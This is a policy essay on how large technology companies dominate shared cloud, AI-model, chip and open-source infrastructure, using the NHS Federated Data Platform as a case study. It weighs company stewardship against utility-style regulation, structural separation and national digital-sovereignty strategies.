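# Large Technology Companies as Stewards of Shared Computing and Software: Concentration, Dependence and Policy Options

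## What is shared, who runs it, and what dependence means

Shared computing and software are the machines and programs that many organisations use in common. They include data centres that companies rent out over the internet, AI models that firms sell access to, the chips that run those models, and free code that programmers copy into their own products. A bank, a hospital and a video game may all rely on the same servers and code, usually without their users knowing it. Private companies own most of the hardware and employ or fund many of the people who maintain the code. The industry calls Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run the largest data centres, hyperscalers.

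### One hospital tool, from the screen to the chip

Scheduling surgery in an English hospital now involves most of these suppliers. Staff need to know what each patient requires and which operating theatres are free, but hospitals often keep this information in separate computer systems. Since 2024 the National Health Service (NHS) has been connecting these systems through its Federated Data Platform. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the platform as an overlay that gives staff a single view of the data without copying everything into one central database.

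The application is the part that staff see. Here it is the Inpatients Care Coordination Solution, which helps clinical teams find patients who no longer need to be on the surgical waiting list and prioritise the most urgent of the rest, according to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*. NHS staff develop and maintain many of the platform's national products. These products run on Foundry, a data-analysis system from the American software company Palantir, which leads the group of firms that won the contract in November 2023. Other hospitals buy their applications ready-made. Epic, an American maker of hospital-record systems, launched an AI assistant called Emmie in August 2025 that helps patients with tasks such as booking appointments, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Specialist software companies like Palantir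 and Epic supply much of the application layer.

A growing number of applications rely on an AI model, a program that has learned from very large collections of text, images or other data and that other software can send questions to. NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, plans to add AI-assisted scheduling of operating theatres to its platform. It also wants every hospital trust and regional planning board on the platform to have access to large language models, which read and write text. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) reported these plans from a leaked memo. AI models are supplied by specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and by technology groups such as Google and Alibaba, which also have other businesses. Application makers commonly rent a model instead of training their own. When Epic added AI features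 to its hospital software in 2023, it built many of them on a Microsoft service that rents out OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2023). A hospital using those features dealt with Epic, Epic dealt with Microsoft, and Microsoft had its own agreement with OpenAI.

Programmers usually build a tool partly from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs. Many libraries are open-source, meaning their licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The NHS platform does its heavy calculation with two open-source programs, Apache Spark and DataFusion, according to the Strategy Unit's *An NHS Analyst's Perspective on the Federated Data Platform* (2025), a set of slides by a hospital trust's head of analytics. Spark divides a large calculation among many computers. It has no seller in the ordinary sense, and both volunteers and company employees maintain it.

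According to the same slides, the platform runs on Amazon's cloud, in a UK data centre. A cloud provider rents out computing, storage and software over the internet. Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, the standard US government definition, describes customers drawing on "a shared pool of configurable computing resources" quickly and with little effort on the provider's side. These resources are housed in giant warehouses of servers, which, according to Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, use millions of gallons of cooling water a day and hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

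Chips are the bottom layer of computing. Ordinary processors suit tasks that can wait their turn, but large AI models need chips that perform thousands of calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. Nvidia sells them together with CUDA, its programming platform, which has become the industry standard (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025, *Unpacking the AI supply chain*). Nvidia relies in turn on specialised firms, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC uses. The word "compute" covers the chips, the data centres around them and the power that runs both.

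Some companies appear at several levels of this chain. Amazon runs the servers under the NHS platform, designs chips of its own and offers its own AI models, and Google and Microsoft have a similar spread. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, found that the biggest American firms work in more layers than they did in the early 2000s. (Their scheme has five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Open-source code runs through all of them.)

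The US Congressional Research Service has likened the cloud to electricity and water, since a provider generates an essential service remotely and delivers it over a network. But oversight differs. Electricity suppliers in most countries answer to a regulator that can review their prices and refusals to serve, whereas a cloud customer has a contract and the provider's terms of service. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that such terms work as private rules, because they can determine what research a customer may do, how long the provider retains data and when it may suspend an account.

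### Using code and steering it

An open-source licence sets out who may use the code, but not who decides how it develops. Maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes into a project and publish new versions, make those decisions. A hospital programmer could alter a copy of Spark, but the change would reach other people's copies only if a maintainer accepted it.

The parts of the NHS platform differ in who may use them and who controls their development. Anyone may use and change Spark, but its maintainers, working under the Apache Software Foundation, direct its development. The NHS may use Foundry for as long as its contract lasts, while Palantir keeps the intellectual property and directs the software's development. The platform's Canonical Data Model, a common scheme for describing health data, belongs to NHS England, which commissioned it and so has the legal right to take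 it to another supplier.

Users who dislike a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing the copy independently. The Institute for Research Software's *Software Sustainability and Companies* recounts the best-known case. Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, the company behind the free office suite OpenOffice, and sharply reduced the number of developers working on it. Worried contributors used the same code to start LibreOffice, which is still under development and widely used. But a fork needs people to fix bugs, keep the code secure and persuade users to move, so the right to fork is worth little to a hospital that has no programmers to spare.

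A software foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's assets, such as its name, and sets rules for how the companies behind it share decisions, so that control is settled before a dispute starts. Google gave Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many servers, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and Meta has given React, a toolkit for building web pages, to a new React Foundation. Both bodies belong to the larger Linux Foundation. A foundation cannot compel its backers to keep paying. For this reason, the Institute for Research Software doubts that donating software to a foundation settles whether a company will still support it next year, though it thinks neutral ground for companies and individual contributors does help.

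### Concentration and dependence

Concentration is the share of a market held by its few largest suppliers. A customer is dependent on a supplier when leaving would be slow, costly or impossible. The technical, contractual and financial obstacles to leaving are called lock-in. Gambacorta and Shreeti find both concentration and dependence in AI chips, where one designer dominates and its users face high switching costs. Either condition can also occur alone.

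Palantir's position in the NHS comes close to dependence without concentration. In June 2026 the British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee stressed that Palantir was not the only company able to supply the "middleware", or connecting software, that public bodies need (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). Yet the committee's full report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), names Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers on which the state has come to depend. Any company could bid when NHS England held its tender, but the existence of rivals helped hospitals much less once they had fitted their data and routines to the winner's product. The Strategy Unit slides are favourable to the platform but describe lock-in as a likely problem with any single national system. On that view, lock-in results from the decision to have one system, and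 having many willing suppliers would not have prevented it.

AI models are closer to a case of concentration without dependence. Gambacorta and Shreeti observe that only a handful of firms produce foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. But they judge this layer more open to competition than chips or cloud, because customers can choose among several hundred models. A company whose software sends a question to a model and gets text back can often switch to a rival's model and retest the results. Switching gets harder as the software becomes more complex, and a hospital would have to repeat its safety checks before any change. Marciniak points out that competing models may also run on the same cloud or the same chips, so a customer can change its model and still depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

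According to Marciniak, the danger to people's rights is greatest when the provider of an important service is hard to replace, decides opaquely and makes decisions that nobody can effectively review. Marciniak does not include market share among these conditions or treat corporate size as wrong in itself.

### Three tests of dependence

Whether a customer is dependent on a supplier is determined by how much time and money leaving would take, who can change the terms, and what stops working if the supplier fails.

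The NHS's contract with Palantir is a good test of how easily a customer can leave a supplier, because NHS England tried to make leaving easy. It initially committed to only three years, with options to extend. It also secured the right to export data at any time and agreed terms for moving to another supplier. The committee of MPs wanted the government to use the break point in March 2027. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the health minister, James Frith, instead told Parliament in November 2026 that the contract would run for two more years and end in 2029. Frith said "We must avoid over-dependence" and called the extension a bridge.

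The dates are still tight. The formal search for a new contract begins in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, so it should end between January and June 2029. The two-year extension expires in March 2029. If the 18 months cover only the choice of supplier, almost no time remains for moving hospitals across, although the original contract allows two further one-year extensions. According to a government answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page, an exit would involve running the procurement, bringing in the replacement, supporting users through the change and keeping the service going meanwhile. Exporting the data deals with only part of this, and tools that staff have built inside Foundry may need rebuilding elsewhere. NHS England expects all its providers to be using the platform's core products by the financial year 2028/29, so there will be more to move at the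 end than there is now. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid again.

The NHS is better protected against changes in terms than customers on standard contracts. Its contract bars Palantir from marketing NHS data or using it to develop new products, and Palantir cannot change that clause on its own. In 2021 Docker, whose tools package software so that it runs the same way on any machine, began requiring larger businesses to subscribe to use its desktop product, and in 2024 it announced new download limits. Anaconda, which distributes software for data analysis, also changed the terms of its main download repository in 2024. Much of the code that people obtained through these companies was open-source, but the licences did not prevent these changes because the companies owned the products and download services around it.

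The effects of a failure differ by layer. In October 2025 human error caused outages at Amazon's cloud and then at Microsoft's. Ramzanali calls both minor, yet the Amazon outage interrupted WhatsApp and Signal and kept some people out of their bank accounts, and the Microsoft one took down the websites of Alaska Airlines and Costco. A failure of the NHS scheduling tool should be less disruptive. Hospitals' own systems still hold the primary clinical record, so without the platform staff would go back to looking things up one system at a time, which is slower and possible only while they remember how. NHS England also has the right to step in and run the service itself in an extreme event. That right would be of little use if the fault were in Amazon's data centre, because the software would have nothing to run on.

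When a company abandons an open-source project, by contrast, existing copies keep working, but the supply of security fixes and new versions ends. Users may take months to notice.

### Four positions on who should be in charge

Company stewardship is the view that large firms have the money, skill and commercial motive to run shared infrastructure better than anyone else would. Supporters of market regulation, Ramzanali among them, would keep private providers but make them treat customers equally and let them leave cheaply, and some would separate the cloud businesses from their parent companies. National control appeals to those who, like the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, see reliance on foreign suppliers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit. They want more domestic capacity to secure what they call digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the technology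 it relies on. Under common ownership, foundations or public bodies would hold the code, and in some versions the computers too, on behalf of everyone who uses them.

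## The case for large companies as stewards

Amazon and Microsoft have made the case for company stewardship mainly in arguments with competition regulators. They claim that customers already get cheap and improving services from firms that must compete for their business, and that government intervention would do more harm than good. Trade associations and some economists accept much of this. Separately, AI governance researchers have argued that having a small number of large data-centre operators is useful because governments could use them to monitor dangerous AI development.

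### Scale and who pays for capacity

An AI data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI developers often rent computing because of the upfront cost and economies of scale of these sites, which can hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. An operator with many customers spreads the cost of buildings, power connections and engineers over all of them. It can also rent one customer's idle chips to another, whereas a hospital that bought its own would pay for them even when they sat unused overnight.

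Microsoft told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, that sustained spending by a group of established competitors had brought better cloud services at falling prices. In a later hearing, according to the CMA's *Summary of hearing with Microsoft on Tuesday 16 July 2024* (2024), Microsoft complained that the regulator had not identified a "realistic counterfactual", meaning a market that could exist and would serve customers better.

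Falling cloud prices do not prove that providers face strong competition. Each generation of computing hardware does more work for the same money, so a monopolist's prices would probably fall too. How much of the saving reaches customers depends on whether providers have to compete for them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA's approach*.

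The companies also present themselves as builders of capacity that Europe would otherwise lack. Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* points to the tens of billions of euros the company has committed to data centres in France, Germany, Spain and elsewhere. It also lists an €11 billion German data centre from STACKIT, a European provider, and investments by newer cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Amazon cites these to show that the market is open, and they help support that claim, but they also make it less plausible that only the largest companies would build data centres in Europe.

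Large companies have a clearer advantage in filling the largest orders. *AI won't become a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and few firms could fill an order that size. OpenAI deserves some of the credit, though, because a customer's promise to spend that much removes much of the builder's risk.

A company also builds for its own reasons. Microsoft paused part of its data-centre expansion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the pause as a strategic choice. He did not want Microsoft to become a low-margin "hoster for one company", meaning OpenAI, or to be stuck with ageing hardware, according to eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*. Oracle caught up in the meantime. The decision may have been right for shareholders, but anyone who needed the computing power had to hope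 that another large company would build it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Edwards that AI would not become a bubble as long as everyone stayed "thoughtful and disciplined". If they do not, capacity that depends on companies' optimism could shrink quickly.

### What market shares leave out

Some specialists think regulators read too much into the size of the largest providers. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), a competition lawyer and an economist, call market shares and profit margins "static" measures, meaning that they describe a market at one moment. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, they argue that in a young industry it is more useful to ask whether firms keep investing and innovating, and whether newcomers can raise money.

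Meyers and Bourreau find competition among AI developers healthy on those tests. Many developers now adapt an existing open model instead of paying to train a new one, and more of the computing work consists of adapting and running models, which smaller data centres can handle. They judge that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have on balance helped AI competition, because these companies made it cheaper for developers to start and invested in many of them. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, but the views are the authors' own.

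Meyers and Bourreau are less sure about rented AI computing, where the three companies hold very strong positions and appear to win an even higher share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers. They call this a potential concern and recommend that authorities keep watching. They also acknowledge that authorities in some older digital markets concluded they had waited too long.

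Their preferred evidence, heavy spending by the market leaders, may show that the leaders feel pressure from rivals or that nobody else can keep up. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed to put Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on "gatekeepers". It counted the two companies' larger investments and capacity against them, according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*. A better test is whether newcomers take customers from the leaders. Meyers and Bourreau's own account suggests that newcomers among AI developers mostly did not do so in 2025.

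Amazon argued that the DMA did not fit its cloud business. It said that a search engine or an app store stands between businesses and consumers and can affect who reaches whom, whereas its cloud business rents out servers, has no relationship with its customers' users and sets none of the terms between them. Many customers, it said, use the cloud only for internal work such as accounting or factory control. Amazon added that another EU law, the Data Act, already requires providers to make switching easier, and that a second set of rules would raise costs and drive investment away. It also cited a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers.

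The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hospital that keeps its email with Microsoft and its records with Amazon has two providers but may be unable to leave either.

On the legal point, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) took the opposite view, that the two clouds are an important gateway between businesses and their customers even though neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. NetChoice, an American trade association, accused the Commission of stepping around its own rules in *When the Rules Don't Fit, Europe Rewrites Them*. The Act does allow the Commission to designate companies below the thresholds after an investigation, so the complaint is better understood as one about predictability, which matters to firms planning a data centre years ahead.

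Microsoft's main complaint was about Google. A spokesperson told Foo that "ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", Google's family of AI models, would tilt the market in a harmful way. Microsoft repeated the criticism when the Commission made its decision final on 8 December, while Amazon said it would go to court, according to Foo's *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group and one of Microsoft's fiercest critics, called for an investigation of Google's cloud as well in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*.

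The industry is divided in Britain too. The trade association CCIA told the CMA that licensing terms attached to one product can restrict competition in the cloud, citing the regulator's finding that such terms had hurt Amazon and Google. Microsoft strongly disagreed with that finding. Amazon presents the CMA's decision not to put its cloud under special rules as proof of a healthy market, but Slaughter and May attributes the decision to steps Amazon and Microsoft took to lower the cost of moving data out and to make their services work better with others. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) describes its changes as a response to issues the CMA had raised, and limits them to customers in the UK. Regulatory pressure evidently contributed to the better terms.

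### Security staff and spare data centres

A hospital may have a handful of people who understand computer security, and a town hall may have none. A large provider can use the fees from many thousands of customers to pay specialists to work around the clock. Heim and colleagues make this point about AI developers, arguing that because a provider holds sensitive data for many clients, one improvement in its security benefits them all. They add that clients must still protect their own systems.

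Large providers also have data centres in many regions, which helps them keep working during local disruptions. A fire in a town hall's only server room could stop its services for weeks, while a cloud provider can move the work to another building.

But a provider that can afford good security does not always deliver it. In 2023 a Chinese state-backed group broke into Microsoft's online email service. An official review attributed the break-in to "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft". Opening a 2024 hearing prompted by the review, the chair of a U.S. congressional committee said that the company's place in the nation's infrastructure carried "heightened responsibility".

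Spare data centres give little protection against a fault in software that every site runs. Microsoft's email service failed for 24 hours in November 2026, and one of the company's executive vice presidents put the damage at "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of internal memos. Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by giving its engineers more AI agents to help find the cause.

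Smith apologised on American television on 22 November. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Smith denies that AI or a cyberattack caused the outage and calls it "a perfect storm". Smith also told viewers to expect more trouble, saying "I think we have to be prepared, frankly, for the coming months" (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Smith explained that AI has made it much easier to find weaknesses in code, so organisations are racing to repair them before attackers get in. This leaves less time to test each repair and raises the risk of breaking something, particularly on older systems. Smith urged companies to modernise their equipment and work more closely with government.

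Smith's explanation supports part of the security argument. A hospital that runs its own servers has just as many repairs to make as a large provider but far fewer people to test them, so moving to the provider may well reduce its failures. However, if one hospital's own server breaks, a nearby hospital can take its patients, whereas if both rent from the same provider, they lose their systems at the same time when it fails. Choosing the largest provider can therefore be right for each customer while adding to a national risk that none of them would choose.

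### Paying for open-source work

Open-source projects tend to begin with enthusiasm, and the tedious work comes later. In *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Collier (2026) draws on more than ten years' experience with OpenStack, an open-source program for running clouds. Collier became head of the PyTorch Foundation in February 2026. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, came out of Meta. Collier observes that the hardest problems appear after a project succeeds, once organisations rely on it daily and a careless change can disrupt all of them. Someone then has to test every release on many kinds of chip, keep the documentation accurate and warn users about changes well in advance.

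It is hard to keep volunteers maintaining shared software for years. Companies will pay for this work because their products depend on the software, or because they have something to sell alongside it. A chip maker, for example, wants programmers to be able to use its chips, and Collier reports that new AI chips increasingly support PyTorch first. Users who pay nothing also benefit. When Meta's engineers fix a security flaw in PyTorch, university laboratories get the fix too.

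This works as long as sponsors want roughly what other users need. Where they differ, sponsors gain influence by paying for the work, even if they demand nothing. Engineers on a chip maker's payroll will naturally make PyTorch run fast on that company's chips and write clear instructions for them. PyTorch support for other chips lags behind, and users drift towards the chip that works best. Collier warns that if attention tilts too far in one direction, "choice narrows even without intent". The PyTorch Foundation responds by running its projects without favouring any contributor or seller, but it cannot supply engineers for a chip whose maker sends none.

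Sponsors may also keep their improvements to themselves, in which case their spending does little for other users. Collier recalls that OpenStack seldom split openly into rival versions, but companies added extensions that never became part of the common code, and some teams postponed upgrades or maintained private fixes to protect themselves from instability.

Companies sometimes use the language of openness about products they own outright. Microsoft told the CMA in 2026 that competitors can build on its products with openly available tools. Such access lets competitors use the products but gives them no control rights, meaning the power to decide how the products develop.

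### Cloud providers as checkpoints

Governments that want to regulate the most powerful AI models have trouble finding out who is building them. They rely largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing reasons to obscure the facts. But training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre, and if the developer rents them, the owner already measures their use for billing.

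Heim and colleagues would give computing providers legal duties like those of banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. A provider would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, check customers' reports to government against those records and, in some cases, cut off a customer that broke the rules.

Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic hardware data should be enough for providers to tell training a new model from running an existing one, and to estimate how much computing power the training took. Providers cannot see which data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

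The United States began to build such a system in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any successor would share the weaknesses that Heim and colleagues saw in it. Better algorithms let developers train a powerful model with less computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer powerful models each year. A developer could also stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. Providers would have to share information to detect this, which is easier among five companies than among fifty, so on this point the argument does favour concentration.

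Heim and colleagues do not defend concentration, and they recognise the main difficulty, which is that providers have conflicts of interest. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's and with each other's. A provider policing its rivals would have reason to be strict with them, and its records could show how much computing power their next model was taking. It would have reason to be lenient with its own models or a partner's. Heim and colleagues speak of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both parties profit from rapid progress.

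They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers, with competition law to limit the closest partnerships. These measures could work, but a government would need inspectors who understand AI data centres well enough to catch a false report, so using the providers as checkpoints would save it less effort than first appears. The scheme would suit an industry with a few large operators that had no AI models of their own to protect, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models.

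Customers abroad also worry that an American provider's checkpoint may serve the American government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 US authorities used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. In 2017 Microsoft had proposed that large technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland", refusing to side with any government in a cyberattack. Five years later it helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. Few people in Europe objected, but customers elsewhere could see that Microsoft could reinterpret its promise of neutrality. If they distrust the checkpoint, they can take their work to a country without one. For close allies, Heim and colleagues propose that the provider report to the customer's own government instead of Washington.

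## The cases for limiting their control

A customer who distrusts an American provider may want one that answers to the customer's own government. Other critics would keep the American provider but regulate it, and some object to any private company running shared systems. Campaigners often make these complaints together, but a policy that settles one may leave the others unresolved. A rule that protects Amazon's customers from Amazon does not protect them from the US government, and replacing Amazon with a British company would leave a private firm in charge.

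### Regulating the cloud as a utility

Supporters of market regulation argue that organisations now need the cloud much as they need electricity, but that the companies selling it face too little competition. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for a dedicated regulator to audit and stress-test providers and make them serve every customer on fair terms. The institute would leave most of the cloud in private hands, with the state as an investor and a more careful buyer. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), written for a policy group at Vanderbilt University, adds draft legislation for the US Congress.

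Ramzanali finds five faults in the market: three companies hold about two-thirds of it, their parent companies compete with their customers, the parents also own large unrelated businesses, customers cannot see what others pay, and leaving is expensive. The argument for strong remedies rests mostly on the conflict between provider and customer. A developer of AI models may rent servers from Google, which sells the competing Gemini models, and cannot check whether it gets chips as quickly as Google's own teams do.

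Some evidence suggests that large providers favour certain customers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found that these providers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in. One provider held back scarce chips from a start-up to supply a large AI partner. A provider can also use an unrelated part of its business to put pressure on a customer. Amazon reportedly let WarnerMedia launch HBO Max on Fire TV, Amazon's television device, only if WarnerMedia extended its contract for Amazon's cloud services.

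The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that the cloud owners profit whichever way AI develops. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become cheaper to run, people use them more and the owners' costs fall. AI Now made this argument while calling AI an unproven technology with little demand. That judgement now looks wrong, but heavy demand strengthens the argument. AI Now also questions Amazon's use of CoreWeave as evidence of an open market. When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares to the public in 2025, its financial documents showed heavy debts and almost complete reliance on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it competes.

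The oldest remedy is a duty to treat customers equally, which lawyers call neutrality. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge "reasonable and just" prices, publish them and stop discriminating between customers. Ramzanali would make cloud providers accept any lawful and reasonable use, and give customers in similar positions the same access, prices and quality. Providers could not offer discounts in return for spending commitments, give free credits, put favoured customers first when chips run short, charge for moving data out, or use customers' private data to copy their products. They would also have to publish their rules for refusing service, setting prices and allocating scarce capacity.

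The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission on a planned EU law, goes further on price. It proposes requiring providers to show that their published prices are in proportion to their costs, and to offer the same prices to everyone. The institute puts the leading providers' profit margins at 20–40% and expects these rules to save customers money. It also wants providers to report their computing capacity, because a European Commission workshop in June 2025 revealed that nobody knew how much Europe had.

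Cost-based prices would be much harder to enforce than equal prices. A regulator can check for equal treatment by comparing two customers' bills, but to check costs it has to decide how much of a shared data centre to charge to each service, how fast a chip loses its value and what profit is fair. The provider knows far more about all of these than the regulator does. When there are only three large sellers, publishing prices also gives each less reason to cut them, because the others can see the cut at once and match it.

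Equal treatment is harder to apply when chips are short, because some customers have to wait. Ramzanali's rule applies to customers in similar positions, and OpenAI, which ordered $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, is not in a similar position to a hospital. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether the regulator accepted a customer's size as a legitimate reason to serve it first. Even so, requiring providers to publish how they allocate scarce chips would be a small burden, and it would make the favouritism that the Federal Trade Commission found much easier to spot.

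Separation is a stronger remedy. In 1906 Congress separated railways from coal mining, since a railway that sold coal had reason to keep wagons from rival mines. American law has also kept banks out of other businesses at various times. In the cloud, Ramzanali would separate rented computing and the tools for building software on it from the AI models, AI applications and finished software that depend on them. Amazon would have to sell its cloud business, and the new company could not share staff or board members with Amazon. A government agency would decide which side each of the hundreds of cloud products falls on, but the companies would have to separate even if the agency had not finished.

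Ramzanali thinks shareholders might gain from a separation, because some customers hesitate to rent from a competitor and investors often value unrelated businesses less when one company owns them all. Opponents can reply that the parent's money built the cloud. In the early years it did, and the Open Markets Institute says the three companies covered their clouds' losses from other businesses. Amazon's cloud relies much less on that support now. It earns about 60% of the company's operating income, so a separation would be more likely to leave the shopping business short of money than the data centres.

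A more serious weakness is that Ramzanali's rules would not cover computing that a company owns and uses itself. Meta could keep building data centres for its own AI, and Google could presumably sell its cloud rental business and keep the machines that train Gemini. Separation would therefore protect developers that rent computing from being squeezed by their cloud provider, but they would still compete with companies that own their computers.

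Supporters of regulation also want customers to be able to leave. Data portability means a customer can take its data to another provider, just as a 1996 law requires American telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers. Interoperability means services from different providers can exchange data as they work. Ramzanali gives the example of a life science company that stores its data with Amazon, analyses it with Microsoft's specialised tools and trains its AI models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips. An agency would decide which products have to connect, based on how popular they are and whether connecting them is technically feasible, and providers would pay for building the connections. European law already requires some of this.

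Ramzanali's proposed ban on special discounts and free credits would cost start-ups, students, researchers and public bodies substantial sums. In 2025 Amazon offered US federal agencies discounts worth up to $1 billion. But the French competition authority warns that credits reach customers "at a time when they are making long-term structural choices", so a customer may later pay many times what the credits were worth because leaving has become too expensive. This is a good reason for a large hospital group to be wary of credits, but a start-up that uses them for two years and then closes gets free computing and never pays those later costs. Limiting the size and duration of credits would probably do less harm than banning them.

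Customers would also lose some convenience. Marciniak, though critical of the large companies, accepts that a company that owns several layers can lower costs and produce a service whose parts fit together. A hospital might well prefer to buy its cloud, office software and AI assistant from Microsoft in one contract. After a separation it could still buy the same products separately, but someone would have to make them work together, and many hospitals have nobody to do that.

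### Control by foreign governments

Even if all these rules worked and the NHS could move its platform from Amazon to Microsoft in a weekend, both companies would still be subject to American courts and sanctions. The Open Markets Institute cites a case from May 2025, when Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the US government imposed sanctions on the court. According to *Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR in November 2026, the United States has also restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them.

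Governments say they want digital sovereignty, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. IPPR defines it broadly as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. The Open Rights Group, in *UK needs digital sovereignty strategy*, also writes of control, over infrastructure, data and technology. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, emphasise choice. They reject isolation and consider a country sovereign if it can make meaningful choices about the technologies it relies on, without dependencies that narrow those choices. Feeney (2026), in *Sovereignty by design*, complains that the term has no agreed definition. In November 2025, France and Germany launched a joint task force whose jobs include developing indicators of sovereignty for cloud and AI (Cámara and Schoemaker).

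These definitions lead to different policies. A country that could move between Amazon, Microsoft and a European provider within a few months would have plenty of choice without controlling any of them, and good market regulation might be enough to achieve this. Control would require someone within the country's jurisdiction to be able to keep the service running when a foreign government wanted it stopped.

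Different parties can also control different parts of a system. The House of Lords Library describes how digital sovereignty is commonly divided into physical infrastructure, code and data. In the NHS platform, NHS England controls the data, Palantir most of the code and Amazon the servers, which are in Britain. The data never leave the country, but the two American companies between them could still stop the platform from working.

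American providers have responded with "sovereign cloud" products for Europe, and Microsoft has promised to resist any American order to restrict its European services. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute for international relations, calls this "digital sovereignty washing", because the products address European political worries but leave the underlying dependence in place. The Open Markets Institute thinks such promises are better than nothing but doubts that they would survive determined pressure from Washington. That doubt seems right, since a company that challenges an order in court may lose.

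The more ambitious remedy is to build up domestic suppliers, often called national champions. Filer and Turrini (2025) report that a Franco-German summit in November 2025 launched a "Sovereign AI for Public Administration" project with the French AI developer Mistral and the German software company SAP. In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* mentions a proposal by the Cambridge researcher Aleksei Turobov. Under this proposal, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2026), the government would set aside a growing share of its non-defence AI spending for firms that are both UK-owned and UK-based.

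Others doubt that a medium-sized country can do this alone. IPPR describes one British camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can get, and another that would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries need. IPPR leans towards the second camp but thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint (a part of the supply chain that others cannot do without) by itself, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines. It therefore wants Britain to pool its capabilities with other middle powers, countries that have real technical strength but cannot match the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

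Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* sets out four options. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with one of the AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Hedging costs the least and depends most on being able to switch suppliers easily, so a government that chooses it has good reason to support market regulation too.

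Cost and the quality of the resulting services are both serious objections to national control. Brookings (2026) points out that AI rests on international research, supply chains and data from which no country can separate entirely. A European cloud company would still buy Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The Tony Blair Institute grants that self-sufficiency might make a country more resilient, but warns that it limits the country's chances to gain influence over others. IPPR's plan assumes that Britain will keep using the leading American models. A hospital restricted to a domestic model might get worse answers, leaving its patients worse off in order to guard against a risk that may never materialise.

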